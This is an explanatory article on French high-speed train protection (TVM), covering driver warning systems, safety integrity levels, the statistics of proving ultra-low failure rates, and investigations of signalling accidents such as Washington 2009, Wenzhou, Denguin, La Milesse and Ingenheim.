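Older railway systems often require the driver only to acknowledge a warning. Under Britain's Automatic Warning System (AWS), a horn sounds in the cab as a train approaches a signal at caution or danger. The brakes come on automatically unless the driver presses a button within a few seconds. Pressing the button stops the horn and prevents the automatic braking, whether or not the train slows down.

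AWS uses the same horn for a caution signal as for a red one. On a busy line a driver may cancel it many times in a shift, almost always correctly, and cancelling can become a habit. On 5 October 1999 a driver leaving Paddington station in London cancelled the warning for a red signal at Ladbroke Grove, passed the signal and collided with an express. Thirty-one people died, including both drivers, so nobody could ask whether habit was to blame. Britain has since added equipment that stops a train at a red signal even if the driver has cancelled the horn.

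France has a similar system on its conventional lines. A metal brush under the train touches a ramp between the rails that railway staff call a crocodile, and a lamp flashes in the cab if the signal is restrictive. The driver must press a button in time or the train stops. According to EPSF's current guide, the indication is the same for an amber warning, several kinds of speed restriction and a red signal. Pressing the button shows that the driver noticed something, but not what they understood.

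COVIT has no button for cancelling an intervention for excess speed. The intervention ends only when the driver runs at a permitted speed, so the driver cannot cancel it out of habit. The button for passing an Nf board works only after the train has stopped. If COVIT is out of service, however, each new lower speed limit triggers a warning that the driver can cancel, much as on a conventional line.

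VACMA is more like AWS, since a driver can satisfy both by reflex. The weakness is less serious in VACMA, which is meant to detect incapacity, because a driver who still responds by reflex is at least conscious. In AWS, the same reflex counts as evidence that the driver will obey the signal.

### Why there is still a driver

A computer driving on TVM data would never fall asleep or misread the display, but TrainWeb's explanation for keeping a driver is that the system adapts poorly to unforeseen situations. The rules for interventions help in assessing this explanation. After COVIT brakes the train, somebody has to work out whether it was going too fast or the equipment was faulty. Somebody also has to look along the track after a stop order and decide whether it is safe to continue at 30 km/h. The driver also watches for things that track circuits don't detect.

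Driverless metros are the best evidence against this view. Lille has run one since 1983 and Paris since 1998. But these trains have an easier task than a TGV. They run on closed tracks, often with doors along the platform edge. At 80 km/h, a train that brakes at 1 m/s² stops in about 250 m, and the next station is seldom far away, so staff can soon reach a broken-down train. A TGV needs 3.5 km to stop and may come to rest in open country.

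The Crisenoy emergency can support either side. It could not have happened on a driverless train, which needs no vigilance device. But once the train had stopped, people had to find out what had happened and decide when it could move again. A driverless train with a fault its designers had not foreseen would need the same help, and that help might take longer to arrive with no driver on board.

Speed supervision also weakens one of the main arguments for replacing drivers. If COVIT catches most cases of excess speed, a driver's ordinary mistakes cause little more than a delay, and the railway still has someone on hand for the rare cases that need a person to intervene. But a driver who seldom has to intervene gets little practice at it.

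A train driven automatically would still need the override. Under ETCS, an on-board unit can drive the train by controlling its traction and brakes, but ERA's *ETCS control elements (CNT)*, a European Union specification, does not let that unit command the emergency brake. Protection remains a separate function, so a computer that drove too fast would be subject to the same kind of check as a human driver.

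## How reliable is the system, and how is that known?

An override can stop a train needlessly or fail to stop one in danger. EPSF's 2016 specification for the on-board equipment sets a target for each. TVM 430 must cause no more than 0.7 incidents per million kilometres, counting delays of more than five minutes and journeys that the train cannot complete. The probability of the speed display failing must be no more than one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per hour of operation.

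The specification is based on a train working 14 hours a day, 335 days a year, or 4,690 hours a year. If the train averages 100 km/h, stops included, the delay target permits one incident every three years. The display target permits one failure every 213,000 years. The permitted delays are 70,000 times as frequent as the permitted display failures.

A railway can check the delay target by counting incidents. Since nobody can count failures over 213,000 years, confidence in the safety target has to come from the design of the equipment, the accident record of high-speed railways, and what happened on ordinary railways that added automatic protection.

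### Integrity levels

Railway engineers assign each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. The European standard EN 50129 ties each level to a tolerable hazard rate, the highest acceptable rate of dangerous failures for a function.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | One failure in |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
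| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |

The years in the table are years of continuous operation. EPSF's target for the display is at the strict end of SIL 4, and EPSF also requires SIL 4 for receiving and processing the codes from the track.

Of the two companion standards, EN 50126 sets out how to manage reliability and safety from the first hazard analysis to maintenance, and EN 50128 covers software. A physical component wears out at a rate that engineers can measure, but a programming mistake is present from the start and causes a failure whenever the right conditions arise. EN 50128 therefore prescribes working methods for each safety integrity level, such as independent checking of the program. A SIL 4 label on software shows how carefully people built it, not a measured failure rate.

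EPSF treats the display as TVM 430's main safety function, with the driver as part of the chain. It accepts a lower safety level for speed supervision, because supervision matters only when the driver has already made a mistake. If a driver misses a limit once in 10,000 hours, and supervision is independently out of order one time in 10,000, the two coincide once in 100 million hours.

The dual-standard equipment, which can also read ETCS, reverses this arrangement. EPSF requires only SIL 2 for the display, a computer screen, but compensates by requiring SIL 4 for speed measurement, speed supervision and the emergency brake command. Drivers of the older trains rely on a very dependable display, whereas on the newer trains a very dependable computer must brake the train if the display is wrong. EPSF accepts the new display under the French principle that a replacement must be at least as safe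 overall as what it replaces.

EPSF also distinguishes TVM, which must guarantee safe stopping by itself, from devices that only contribute to safety, such as the vigilance device (VACMA) and KVB, the speed control used on conventional lines. Those devices supplement the driver and cannot guarantee safe stopping by themselves, so their designers need not build them entirely to safety standards.

### "Over 1 million years"

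TrainWeb gives TVM 430's mean time between dangerous failures as "over 1 million years". A million years is 8.8 billion hours, so the rate is about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ dangerous failures per hour, roughly one-ninth of EPSF's limit for the display.

The figure dates from the 1990s, when TVM 430 had been in service for only a few years, so it must be a calculation. TrainWeb gives no source for it and doesn't say whether it applies to one train, one trackside box or a whole line, which makes a large difference. A fleet of 400 trains, each running for EPSF's 4,690 hours a year, runs for about 1.9 million hours a year in total. If the figure applies to one train, the fleet would have a dangerous failure every 4,700 years. At EPSF's limit, it would have one every 530 years.

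The site's numbers are also open to some doubt. Its companion page, TGVweb's *TGV Accidents*, puts traffic on the high-speed lines at around 10 million passenger-kilometres a year. With 240 trains a day and perhaps 350 passengers on each, the Paris–Lyon line alone exceeds that total in a day. The million-year figure is best read as a designer's estimate that reached the public second-hand.

### Two chains and a shared mistake

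Designers usually reach such a number by duplicating equipment. TVM 430 has two on-board processing chains, A and B. According to TrainWeb, the trackside and on-board computers both use Motorola 68020-class processors, the kind found in early Macintoshes, and run programs written in Ada, a language common in safety-critical work.

Suppose each chain develops a hidden dangerous fault once in 100,000 hours, and a self-test at the start of each 14-hour day finds any such fault. The chance that both chains develop one on the same day is (14 × 10⁻⁵)², or about 2 × 10⁻⁸. Averaged over the 14 hours, that is 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is close to EPSF's limit even though each chain's own fault rate is 10,000 times that limit.

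This result assumes that the two chains fail independently. If 1% of the faults affect both chains at once, they add 10⁻⁷ per hour, about 70 times the figure for independent faults. A shared power supply could cause such faults, so EPSF requires the supply circuit to keep the chains independent. Shared software is harder to deal with, because two computers running the same program on the same data will make the same mistake at the same time.

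Duplication also has two conflicting purposes, safety and punctuality. A second chain makes the train safer but less punctual if the train brakes whenever chains A and B disagree, and more punctual but less safe if either chain may take over alone. TVM 430 has a switch that isolates one chain and lets the train continue on the other, so at least part of its duplication is there to keep trains moving. The dual-standard equipment uses three chains, of which two must agree, so the train can still run when one is faulty. Some of its SIL 4 self-tests run only at start-up, which limits how long the equipment can stay switched on between journeys.

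The argument from design holds only for the exact design the engineers analysed. For example, a train whose antennas are too sensitive may pick up codes meant for the neighbouring track, which is dangerous, while one whose antennas are not sensitive enough will miss codes and stop for no reason. Engineers tune the antennas on the first train of each series, and EPSF accepts the result only for that layout of antennas and surrounding metal, so even removing the train's nose means repeating the calibration. Each new version of the dual-standard software also needs a certificate from an independent assessor.

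### Proving a program correct

Mathematical proof can remove many of the programming mistakes that duplication leaves in place. The best-known railway example is the driverless line 14 of the Paris Metro, whose manufacturer, Matra Transport, wrote the safety-critical software with the B method. Engineers using B first state mathematically what the program must always guarantee. They then turn this statement into code through a series of more detailed versions, proving at each step that the new version still satisfies the one before.

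Patrick Behm and colleagues at Matra described the project in *Météor* (1999). The team wrote about 115,000 lines of B, from which software tools produced 86,000 lines of Ada. Of the some 27,800 statements that had to be proved, a computer proved more than nine-tenths automatically, and engineers guided it through the rest. The team dropped the usual tests of individual program modules, and later testing of the whole system found no errors in the proved software.

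Testing checks a program in some of the situations that may arise, while a proof covers every situation the specification describes. But if the engineers left a danger out of the specification, a program proved correct can still let a train run into that danger. The proof also holds only if the processor executes the program faithfully. Matra dealt with that separately, by attaching check codes to the program's data to detect hardware errors.

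Line 14 is evidence that engineers can prove train-control software of realistic size, but TVM came from another company, so this isn't evidence about TVM itself. EN 50128 strongly recommends formal methods at SIL 4 but accepts other combinations of techniques. For the safety study of TVM, EPSF asks for a risk analysis, a fault tree (which traces an accident back to combinations of faults) and a failure-mode analysis (which works forward from each faulty part).

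### The accident record

SNCF was wrong to call the 2020 derailment at Ingenheim, in Alsace, the first of a TGV in commercial service since 1981 (Associated Press, 2020), because another had derailed at Mâcon in 1992. People have also died in TGV accidents. The 2015 derailment described in BEA-TT's *Rapport d'enquête technique sur le déraillement d'une rame TGV* (2017) killed 11 people during a test run. In April 2026 a TGV driver died when the train hit a truck at a level crossing, according to Daily Sabah's *TGV driver killed when high-speed train hits truck in N. France* (2026). RailTarget reported that the train was travelling at 160 km/h on a section outside the high-speed network.

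Since 1981, no passenger is known to have died in a collision or derailment of a TGV in commercial service on a high-speed line. National statistics cannot confirm this. EPSF's *Rapport d'activité 2025* counts 14 passengers killed on the French network between 2016 and 2025, but does not separate high-speed lines from the rest.

The clean record is only partly due to TVM. It includes the derailment at Ingenheim, where signalling had little to do with the outcome. The train left the rails at 284 km/h with 307 people on board, and 22 of them were hurt. BEA-TT's *Rapport d'enquête technique sur le déraillement d'un TGV* (2022) attributes the low number of injuries to the way the train behaved after derailing. Its articulated cars stayed coupled, and the rails kept guiding the derailed wheels. The front power car came to rest astride the opposite track, but no train was coming.

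Japan's record is longer. The Tokaido Shinkansen, between Tokyo and Osaka, opened in 1964 with automatic train control, which, like TVM, shows speed limits in the cab and brakes trains that exceed them. According to JR Central's *Integrated Report 2025* (2025), the line has carried about 7.2 billion passengers without an accident that killed one of them. The Japanese edition (JR Central, 2025) restricts the claim to train accidents that kill or injure passengers on board. That restriction is necessary because a passenger died at Mishima station in 1995 after a train's doors closed on him, and others have died in crimes on board.

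JR Central credits the record to its staff, procedures and equipment. It has spent more than 4.8 trillion yen on safety since 1987, including earthquake alarms and stronger viaducts as well as train control. Like the French high-speed lines, the Tokaido Shinkansen has no level crossings. Nobody can tell from such a record how many accidents the signalling prevented, because neither railway has run the same trains at the same speed without it.

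Near misses are more common than fatal accidents, so a fall in their number can show an improvement much sooner. Operators reported about 35,000 safety events to EPSF in 2025, across the whole French network. Of these, 288 could have harmed several people at once but did not become serious accidents, compared with an average of 313 a year from 2020 to 2024. But the counts also depend on people's willingness to report. The total number of reported events rose by 12% in 2025, which EPSF attributes mainly to fuller reporting of minor signalling incidents.

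### Adding protection to ordinary lines

Britain and the United States added automatic protection to existing railways, which allows a before-and-after comparison, though the equipment was simpler than TVM or different from it.

Britain chose the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), which supplements the warning horn that drivers could cancel. A transmitter at the signal triggers the brakes on any train that passes the signal at red. A pair of transmitters some distance before the signal acts as a speed trap and triggers the brakes if a train covers the space between them too quickly, even if the driver still intends to stop. By the end of 2003 the railway had installed TPWS at about 12,000 signals, mainly those protecting junctions.

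Trains that passed red signals caused at least five fatal accidents in Britain in the 1990s, the last and worst at Ladbroke Grove. At that rate, there would have been about ten more in the next twenty years, but there were none. If nothing had changed, the chance of this would have been e⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000, so luck is a poor explanation. The industry estimated that the risk from passing red signals was about 90% lower by the end of the 2000s than in early 2001.

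In the years when TPWS was introduced, train companies also changed how they trained drivers, and engineers altered signals that drivers had often misread. The figures are therefore stronger evidence for the combined changes than for any one of them. They also come from a system that most trains never trigger, on trains running much slower than a TGV.

The US Congress required Positive Train Control (PTC) in 2008, after a collision at Chatsworth, California, killed 25 people. PTC must prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by excess speed, entry into work zones and movement through wrongly set points. Railways finished installing it on about 57,500 route miles (92,500 km) at the end of 2020.

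The main estimate of PTC's value is based on past accidents. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, identified more than 150 accidents since 1969 that PTC could have prevented. They killed more than 300 people, or about six a year. Investigators had to judge what would have happened in each accident if PTC had been installed. The estimate may understate the benefit because it leaves out accidents that the board did not investigate, but it may also overstate it by assuming that PTC would always have been switched on and working perfectly.

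These programmes provide good evidence that overrides prevent the accidents they target. But neither can show whether a system fails dangerously once in a million hours or once in a billion, because at either rate it stops almost every train that needs stopping.

### Three billion hours

Could a long enough test settle the matter? Suppose that dangerous failures occur at random, at a constant rate λ. The probability of seeing none in N hours is

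P = e^(−λN)

If the failure rate λ were 3/N per hour, the probability of seeing no failures in N hours would be e⁻³, or about 5%. An engineer who has seen no failures in N hours can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 3/N. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing that the rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years.

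Testing many copies at once would still take decades or longer. The fleet of 400 trains would need 1,600 years, and ten thousand simulators running day and night would need 34. The simulators would also have to reproduce everything that happens on a real railway. Strictly, any change to the software would mean starting the test again.

If 400 trains had run for the 45 years since 1981 without a dangerous failure, they would have accumulated about 84 million hours. The rule of three would give an upper bound on the failure rate of 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, 36 times EPSF's target. This calculation overstates the evidence for TVM, since the fleet was smaller at first, TGVs spend much of their time on conventional lines, and the equipment has changed.

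The Shinkansen's 7.2 billion passengers do not solve the problem, because people on the same train are exposed to the same accidents. If each train carried a thousand passengers for two hours, the total is about 14 million train-hours. That puts an upper bound of about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour on the rate of fatal accidents.

Two papers from 1993 made this difficulty widely known among software engineers. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA showed that statistical testing for such targets would take impossibly long. They also considered whether voting among several independently written programs could solve the problem. But experiments had found that programmers working separately tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, and showing that the programs failed independently at the required level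 would again take an impossibly long test.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini examined how much confidence a failure-free record should give someone with no strong prior opinion. Under a standard assumption of prior ignorance, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failure will run for another t hours without failure with probability t₀/(t₀ + t). This probability is one half when t = t₀, so 84 million failure-free hours would give only an even chance of another 84 million.

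The usual reply is that engineers already know how the system works, have analysed its faults, and for some programs have a proof. EPSF's rules reflect this by allowing operating experience as part of a safety demonstration only if the conditions of use are comparable and the engineers know and control the design.

Littlewood and Strigini had considered this reply and agreed that combining evidence helps, but thought it still fell short for complex software. Two decades later, in *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions* (2013), Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo showed how to combine a belief that a program has no faults with a record of failure-free operation.

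A simple version of the calculation starts with the probability p that the design contains no dangerous fault at all. Let x be the probability that a faulty design would have survived the first 84 million hours. Given a clean record, the chance of a dangerous failure in the next 84 million hours is

(1 − p)x(1 − x) / (p + (1 − p)x)

The numerator is the chance that the design is faulty, survives the first period and fails in the second. The denominator is the chance of no failure in the first period. Nobody knows x, but trying every possible value gives the worst case.

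| Belief that the design has no dangerous fault | Worst-case chance of failure in the next 84 million hours | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17% | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 90% | 2.6% | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 99% | 0.25% | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ |

On these figures, the design argument only has to justify 90% confidence in the program, because the years of service supply the rest of the evidence for a failure rate of one in a billion hours. It is also easier to argue sensibly about whether a simple, heavily analysed program deserves 90% confidence than about whether it fails once in a billion hours or once in ten million.

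The calculation covers only mistakes in the design, so worn or badly maintained parts need their own analysis. The 90% is still a judgement, and it would be harder to defend for a large program that few people fully understand. The record must also be free of dangerous failures, not just accidents, because a wrong-side failure hurts nobody if no other train is following, and it may go unnoticed.

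## What happens when the equipment wrongly reports a clear track?

An override does not protect against a wrong-side failure, in which the equipment falsely reports that it is safe to proceed, because the override relies on that report. If the rails transmit 300 in a block where the code should be 170, COVIT compares the train's speed with 300 and does not brake.

Washington (2009), Wenzhou (2011), Denguin (2014) and La Milesse (2019) are four such cases. None of them was a failure of TVM.

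### Faults that imitate safety

Most faults in a track circuit, such as a cut cable, make it report a train that is not there. More rarely, current reaches the receiver while a train is in the block, and the circuit wrongly reports a clear track, which is called a wrong-side failure. Rust or crushed leaves can cause this by insulating the wheels from the rails, and so can stray current from another source.

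Engineers guard against stray currents by coding the signal so that the receiver accepts only a particular frequency and rhythm. The receiver will normally reject interference from a train's motors, for example, but engineers can guard only against the sources they have thought of.

### Washington, 22 June 2009

A Metro train ran into the back of a stationary one near Fort Totten station in Washington, D.C. Nine people on the moving train died, including its driver, and emergency services took 52 people to hospital. The National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), traces the collision to a track circuit that had stopped detecting trains five days earlier.

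Metro's track circuits detected trains with a coded signal, much as TVM's do. During rush hour, Metro required automatic operation, so a computer controlled acceleration and braking while the driver monitored. Unlike TVM, Metro's equipment sent speed commands into a block only when it detected a train there. As a fail-safe, a train that received no command treated the limit as zero and stopped.

In the faulty block, 225 m long, the receiver kept picking up a signal even when a train was present. The transmitter's amplifier was producing bursts of unwanted oscillation, which reached the receiver through the metal equipment rack instead of the rails. The transmitter's coded signal drove the bursts, so they had the right rhythm and the receiver accepted them. The manufacturer had known that its amplifiers could oscillate but had considered this harmless.

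Almost every train that entered the block after 17 June went undetected there. Each one lost its speed command and began to slow down, but its momentum carried it into the next block, where the equipment detected it again. On the usual timetable, more than a thousand trains would have passed through in this way.

Train 214 was going too slowly to coast through the block. Its driver was operating it manually, against the rules, and following another train. It entered the block at about 40 km/h, below the 72 km/h limit. The train was about 137 m long and stopped entirely inside the block. The NTSB points out that congestion could have slowed an automatically driven train just as much.

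The fail-safe stop had therefore left train 214 in the one place where the system could not detect it, and train 112 was following in automatic mode.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4:56:41 | The speed command to train 112 drops from 89 km/h (55 mph) to 0 |
| about 4:57:03 | Train 112 stops |
| about 4:57:19 | Train 214 stops in the faulty block |
| 4:57:20 | The command to train 112 returns to 89 km/h, and the train accelerates |
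| about 4:58:08 | Train 112 hits train 214 at about 79 km/h |

The last car of train 214 cut into the first car of train 112 and destroyed 84% of that car's length. The NTSB had recommended in 2006 that Metro strengthen these cars, the oldest in its fleet, or retire them sooner.

This sequence would probably differ at one point under TVM. An undetected train should keep receiving speed codes and keep moving, because the detection current carries the code whether or not the system has registered a train. If that train stopped for any other reason, however, the train behind would be in the same danger as train 112.

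### What the driver could see

Investigators found the emergency brake button of train 112 pressed down. The driver had told her passengers that there was a train ahead and that they would be moving shortly, so she was expecting her train to set off again when it did.

The stationary train was on a curve, partly hidden by a fence. In tests, part of it was visible from 360 m away and all of it from 143 m. If the driver had braked the moment she had a full view, she would still have hit it at 39 km/h, or at 71 km/h if she had taken 3 seconds to react. The NTSB concluded that once the train was in full view, there was too little time to avoid a collision.

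That conclusion leaves out the time before the driver had a full view of the other train. The board's figures imply that a train at 89 km/h needed about 180 m to stop. The driver therefore had about 7 seconds from her first partial view to start braking in time to prevent the collision. In that time she had to recognise that the other train was stationary and that her own was not going to brake for it. The automatic control had probably stopped her train safely behind others many times. The NTSB cites research showing that people who supervise highly reliable automation are likely to miss its failures.

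Drivers do sometimes notice in time. In June 2005, on the same metro, a track circuit near Rosslyn station failed to detect two stopped trains, one after the other. Each time, the driver of the following train saw the danger and braked. The drivers estimated they stopped about 15 m and 6 m short of the train ahead.

A TGV driver would have far less chance of avoiding a collision. A driver who saw a stationary train 1 km ahead and instantly braked from 300 km/h at 1 m/s² would still hit it at about 250 km/h.

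### Twenty years of warnings

After the Rosslyn incidents, Metro's engineers suspected a fault between two cables and replaced every component of the circuit, but they never established the cause. When investigators tested some of the old parts in 2009, they found the same kind of oscillation as at Fort Totten. Archived data showed that the Rosslyn circuit had intermittently failed to detect trains since at least October 1988.

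The engineers had also introduced two safeguards. The first improved the test in which technicians place a conductor across the rails to simulate a train's wheels. The Rosslyn circuit had passed this test at its ends but failed to detect trains in the middle, so Metro issued a bulletin requiring a test in the middle as well. None of the technicians interviewed after the 2009 collision mentioned knowing about it. The second safeguard was a program that searched past data for trains that had disappeared from detection. Its developers recommended running it once a month, but Metro had no records showing that anyone had.

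On 17 June 2009, a crew replaced a component that connected the Fort Totten circuit to the rails. They had to raise the transmitter's power from 30% to 55% to make the circuit work with the new part. This made the false signal strong enough to hide a train. The fault was easy to miss because it depended on the exact setting. In later tests it disappeared at both 30% and 60%.

The crew saw the circuit flickering between occupied and clear. They watched two trains go through, reported that the flickering continued, and went off duty. Their leader said the circuit had detected the first train, but the recorded data show it had not. Metro opened a repair order, but nobody acted on it before the collision. Other technicians tested the circuit that same day, but only at one end, where it passed.

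The control centre's computer raised about 8,000 track-circuit alarms a week across the network, classed them as minor, and deleted them after a minute if nobody responded. About 5,000 of them were for blocks that appeared occupied when they were empty. Those faults were on the safe side, but there were so many that the dangerous ones were hard to notice.

Faulty circuits also created "ghost" trains on the controllers' screens. To get rid of them, the software removed any train from the screens, without raising an alarm, once its blocks had all read clear for 30 seconds. It did this more than a thousand times a week, and it could not distinguish a ghost from a real train that the circuits had stopped detecting.

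### Wenzhou, 23 July 2011

The high-speed line through Wenzhou, in eastern China, used the Chinese Train Control System, which, like TVM, sends codes through track circuits and supervises train speed. During a thunderstorm, lightning blew a fuse in the trackside signalling equipment. According to the Chinese government's inquiry, the control computer stopped receiving new data and kept using the last it had received, which showed the track as clear.

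The lightning also damaged communication with a track circuit. A train received abnormal codes there, braked automatically and stood for more than seven minutes while its driver tried to restart it. It had just begun to move when the next train, which had permission to proceed, ran into it at 99 km/h. Forty people died and 172 were injured. The inquiry blamed serious design flaws in the equipment and poor checks before the railway put it into service.

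A fail-safe computer would have treated missing data as a sign that the track was occupied. To do that, it must distinguish a fresh report of a clear track from an old one, for example by giving each report a time limit.

### Denguin, 17 July 2014

The line near Denguin, in south-western France, had lineside signals and used axle counters to detect trains over most of the block concerned. The first failure was a safe one, in which a signal stayed red although the block beyond it was empty. The traffic controller therefore allowed a TGV to pass the signal at no more than 30 km/h.

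A regional train stopped at the same signal at 17:27. About a minute later the light turned green while the TGV was still in the block. The driver set off normally and had reached 128 km/h when he came out of a curve and saw the TGV ahead. He braked, but hit it at about 95 km/h. Forty people were hurt, four of them seriously.

SNCF's *Rattrapage du TGV n°8585 par le TER n°867285 à Denguin* (2014), an internal audit completed nine days later, cleared both drivers and the controllers of any mistake. The auditors found signs of rodents and many partly stripped wires in the signalling cabinet. Their preferred explanation, not yet proved, was that two bare wires had touched and fed current to the relay that switches on the green light.

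The green light was also implausible. The block was 9.9 km long, so a train limited to 30 km/h needed about 20 minutes to clear it. The TGV had received permission to enter only about ten minutes earlier. A maintenance technician working on the fault had watched the TGV leave, and he too took the green light to mean the train had cleared the block.

### La Milesse, 22 December 2019

At La Milesse, near Le Mans, the data were wrong although the sensors worked. BEA-TT's *Rapport d’enquête technique sur la survitesse d’un TGV à La Milesse* (2021) describes how a TGV from Paris to Rennes, running under ETCS Level 2, switched tracks to pass a broken-down train. The safe speed over the points was 100 km/h, but the cab display showed a limit of 170 km/h, and the driver crossed at 165 km/h.

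A barman fell over, but nobody was injured and the train did no damage. The operator's engineers calculated that the risk of overturning had reached 0.7 on a scale where the limit is 1, compared with 0.2 at the correct speed. ETCS was working correctly but with the wrong speed limit, 170 km/h, and would have intervened if the driver had gone far enough above it. The line also has TVM, whose data for these points were right.

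The wrong number came from Hitachi Rail STS, the successor to CSEE, the company that developed TVM. An employee had spent a month typing the line's data from paper plans into a file, and had entered 170 for these points, the usual limit for changing tracks on a French high-speed line. The designers had chosen slower points here because they expected freight trains to use them.

Five stages of checking and testing followed:

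| Stage | What it examined | Why it missed the error |
|---|---|---|
| First check | Two people compared the typed file with the plans | Both overlooked it |
| Second check | Two people compared the generated configuration with the typed file | Both contained 170 |
| Third check | Software compared the final code with that configuration | Both contained 170 |
| Simulator tests | Whether the equipment sent the stored value at the right moment | It did, and nobody compared the value with the plans |
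| Test runs | Mainly changes from one signalling system to another | The train due to cross these points took a different route |

Only the first check compared the speed with the original plans. One of the checkers told investigators that nobody thought about the points, because those on high-speed lines all had a limit of 170 km/h. He also assumed that later tests would catch anything he missed.

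In this part of the data, the first person to check found 23 errors and the second found another 10. If both were equally good at finding errors, and all errors were equally hard to find, each caught about 57% of them, so there were about 41 errors to begin with and 8 remained. The estimate of 8 was too high, since Hitachi found no others when it rechecked the data after the incident. Even so, the ten errors found on the second reading were a good reason to do a third.

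The mistake was also predictable. Three places on the line had unusually slow points for changing tracks, and the employee had entered 170 for all three. A checker corrected the other two but did not tell the colleagues who were checking La Milesse, and Hitachi had no procedure for sharing such findings.

Certifer, the independent assessor, judged the process good enough for the highest safety integrity level. BEA-TT disagreed because that level requires a final validation against the plans, and nobody had done that validation for the speeds.

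The error was discovered partly by luck, two and a half years after the line opened. The driver had felt the suspension working hard but did not think he was in danger. The rules let him either stop the train at once or do nothing. He mentioned the incident to his manager the next day. The manager believed that 170 km/h was impossible on those points, so he assumed the train had used a different set nearby and sent the maintenance company an informal email about that set. Its staff found nothing wrong there and were puzzled, so they looked up the train's actual route.

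The cab display and the override had used the same wrong number, so their agreement was no evidence that it was right. In the cab, the driver could check the number only against the movement of the train, which he didn't feel until he was on the points.

### Checking that a train cannot vanish

A train that enters a block must either still be there or have left it. Metro's protection system did not use this fact. It calculated speed commands from the current state of the track circuits alone, with no record of where trains had been a moment earlier.

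The program that Metro developed after Rosslyn flags any block that becomes clear less than 3 seconds after the next one becomes occupied. A four-car train is about 91 m long, so it would have to travel at about 110 km/h to clear the boundary in 3 seconds, and the speed limit on the line at Fort Totten was 95 km/h. If the block clears sooner than that, the circuit stopped detecting the train while it was still there.

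Such a program, if used once a month, can find a bad circuit but cannot stop the next train. In July 2009, the NTSB urged Metro to check the data continuously and raise automatic alerts. Metro started by working on a more accurate program, because its controllers already received 8,000 alarms a week and additional ones would help little.

A stricter system could keep a block closed until the next block had detected the train. Each missed detection would then stop traffic until somebody confirmed the line was clear. This is safer than an automatic green light, but it works only if the circuits are reliable enough to make such stops rare. Otherwise staff have to send trains past red signals repeatedly, as they did at Denguin.

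Other remedies dealt with the equipment. METRO Magazine's *NTSB* (2009) reported nine recommendations, six of them urgent, on track circuits like Washington's. By the end of that year, the Washington Metro had tested 1,482 more circuits and found the dangerous type of oscillation in 82. In eight of those, it was strong enough to need correction. After the Denguin collision, SNCF's auditors recommended inspecting similar signalling cabinets, keeping critical circuits apart and protecting the wires from rodents.

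Data errors can be caught by checking the data against its original source. Hitachi now requires the second check to use the plans instead of the typed file, and it has considered obtaining the plans in digital form so that nobody has to retype them. BEA-TT also recommended formal methods, the mathematical techniques used on the Paris Metro's line 14, because they can check every value in a large data set. They would catch a number that differs from the plans, but not a mistake in the plans.

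Hitachi corrected the limit at La Milesse in May 2020. When BEA-TT published its report in July 2021, nobody had yet checked from the cab of a train that the display showed 100.

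## Which dangers does the system miss, and what happens when it is switched off?

Even with no faults and correct data, a track circuit can detect a danger only if the danger changes the current in the rails.

| Condition of the track | Effect on the current | What the circuit reports |
|---|---|---|
| A train in the block | The axles short the rails | Occupied |
| A broken rail with an open gap | The gap usually interrupts the circuit | Usually occupied |
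| A broken rail whose ends still touch | Little or none | Usually clear |
| A weld that is starting to crack | None | Clear |
| Earth, a rock or a tree on the track | Usually none | Usually clear |
| A car on the track | Depends on whether metal connects the two rails | Either |
| Ground sinking under the track | None until a rail breaks | Clear |

### Detectors for particular dangers

High-speed lines have extra equipment to detect some of these dangers. If a vehicle breaks through the side of a road bridge over a French line, it cuts electrical wires and the signalling stops trains on the track below. On the line to Marseille, wind gauges trigger lower speed limits in strong crosswinds, and seismic sensors can stop traffic.

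Other detectors beside the track, called hot-box detectors, measure the temperature of the housings around a passing train's axle bearings, because an overheated bearing can break an axle. If a housing is too hot, controllers slow or stop the train. The line from Paris to Strasbourg has 27 of these detectors, according to BEA-TT.

Some of these devices give very little warning. Earthquake alarms detect the first, weaker waves, which travel at about 6 km/s, ahead of the destructive ones, which travel at about 3.5 km/s. If the epicentre is 70 km away, a sensor beside the track picks up the first waves about 8 seconds before the strong shaking arrives. A train braking at 1 m/s² loses only about 30 km/h in that time. Sensors closer to the epicentre give more warning, which is why Japan also places them along its coasts.

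Each device protects against a danger that somebody foresaw, in the places where they expected it. For example, a wire on a bridge does not detect a car that leaves the road 100 m before the bridge.

### Ingenheim, 5 March 2020

Near Ingenheim, a TGV ran into a collapsed slope at 284 km/h. No equipment had warned of the collapse. The hot-box detector 50 m beyond the spot was designed to detect overheated axle bearings.

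The line there runs through a cutting up to 25.5 m deep. BEA-TT found that the cutting's designers had overestimated the strength of the clay in its sides. Several slopes had collapsed during construction, but nobody rechecked the designers' assumption. SNCF Réseau classed the cutting as "sensitive", a category for earthworks that could cause a serious accident, and its inspection rules took account of that.

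The region had more than twice its normal rainfall in February 2020. On 5 March, some time between 7:00 and 7:32, the slope gave way over a width of about 60 m and earth covered the track. An inspection train had run at 220 km/h to open the line that morning, and the last TGV before the accident had passed 32 minutes earlier. None of the drivers had reported a problem.

The driver of TGV 2350 came round a curve and saw earth over both rails, by his estimate about 200 m ahead. At 285 km/h, the train would reach it in 2.5 seconds. He applied the emergency brake and lowered the pantograph, but the train had slowed by only 1 km/h when it hit. Even the inspection train, which ran at 220 km/h, would still have been going faster than 200 km/h when it hit an obstacle first seen at that distance.

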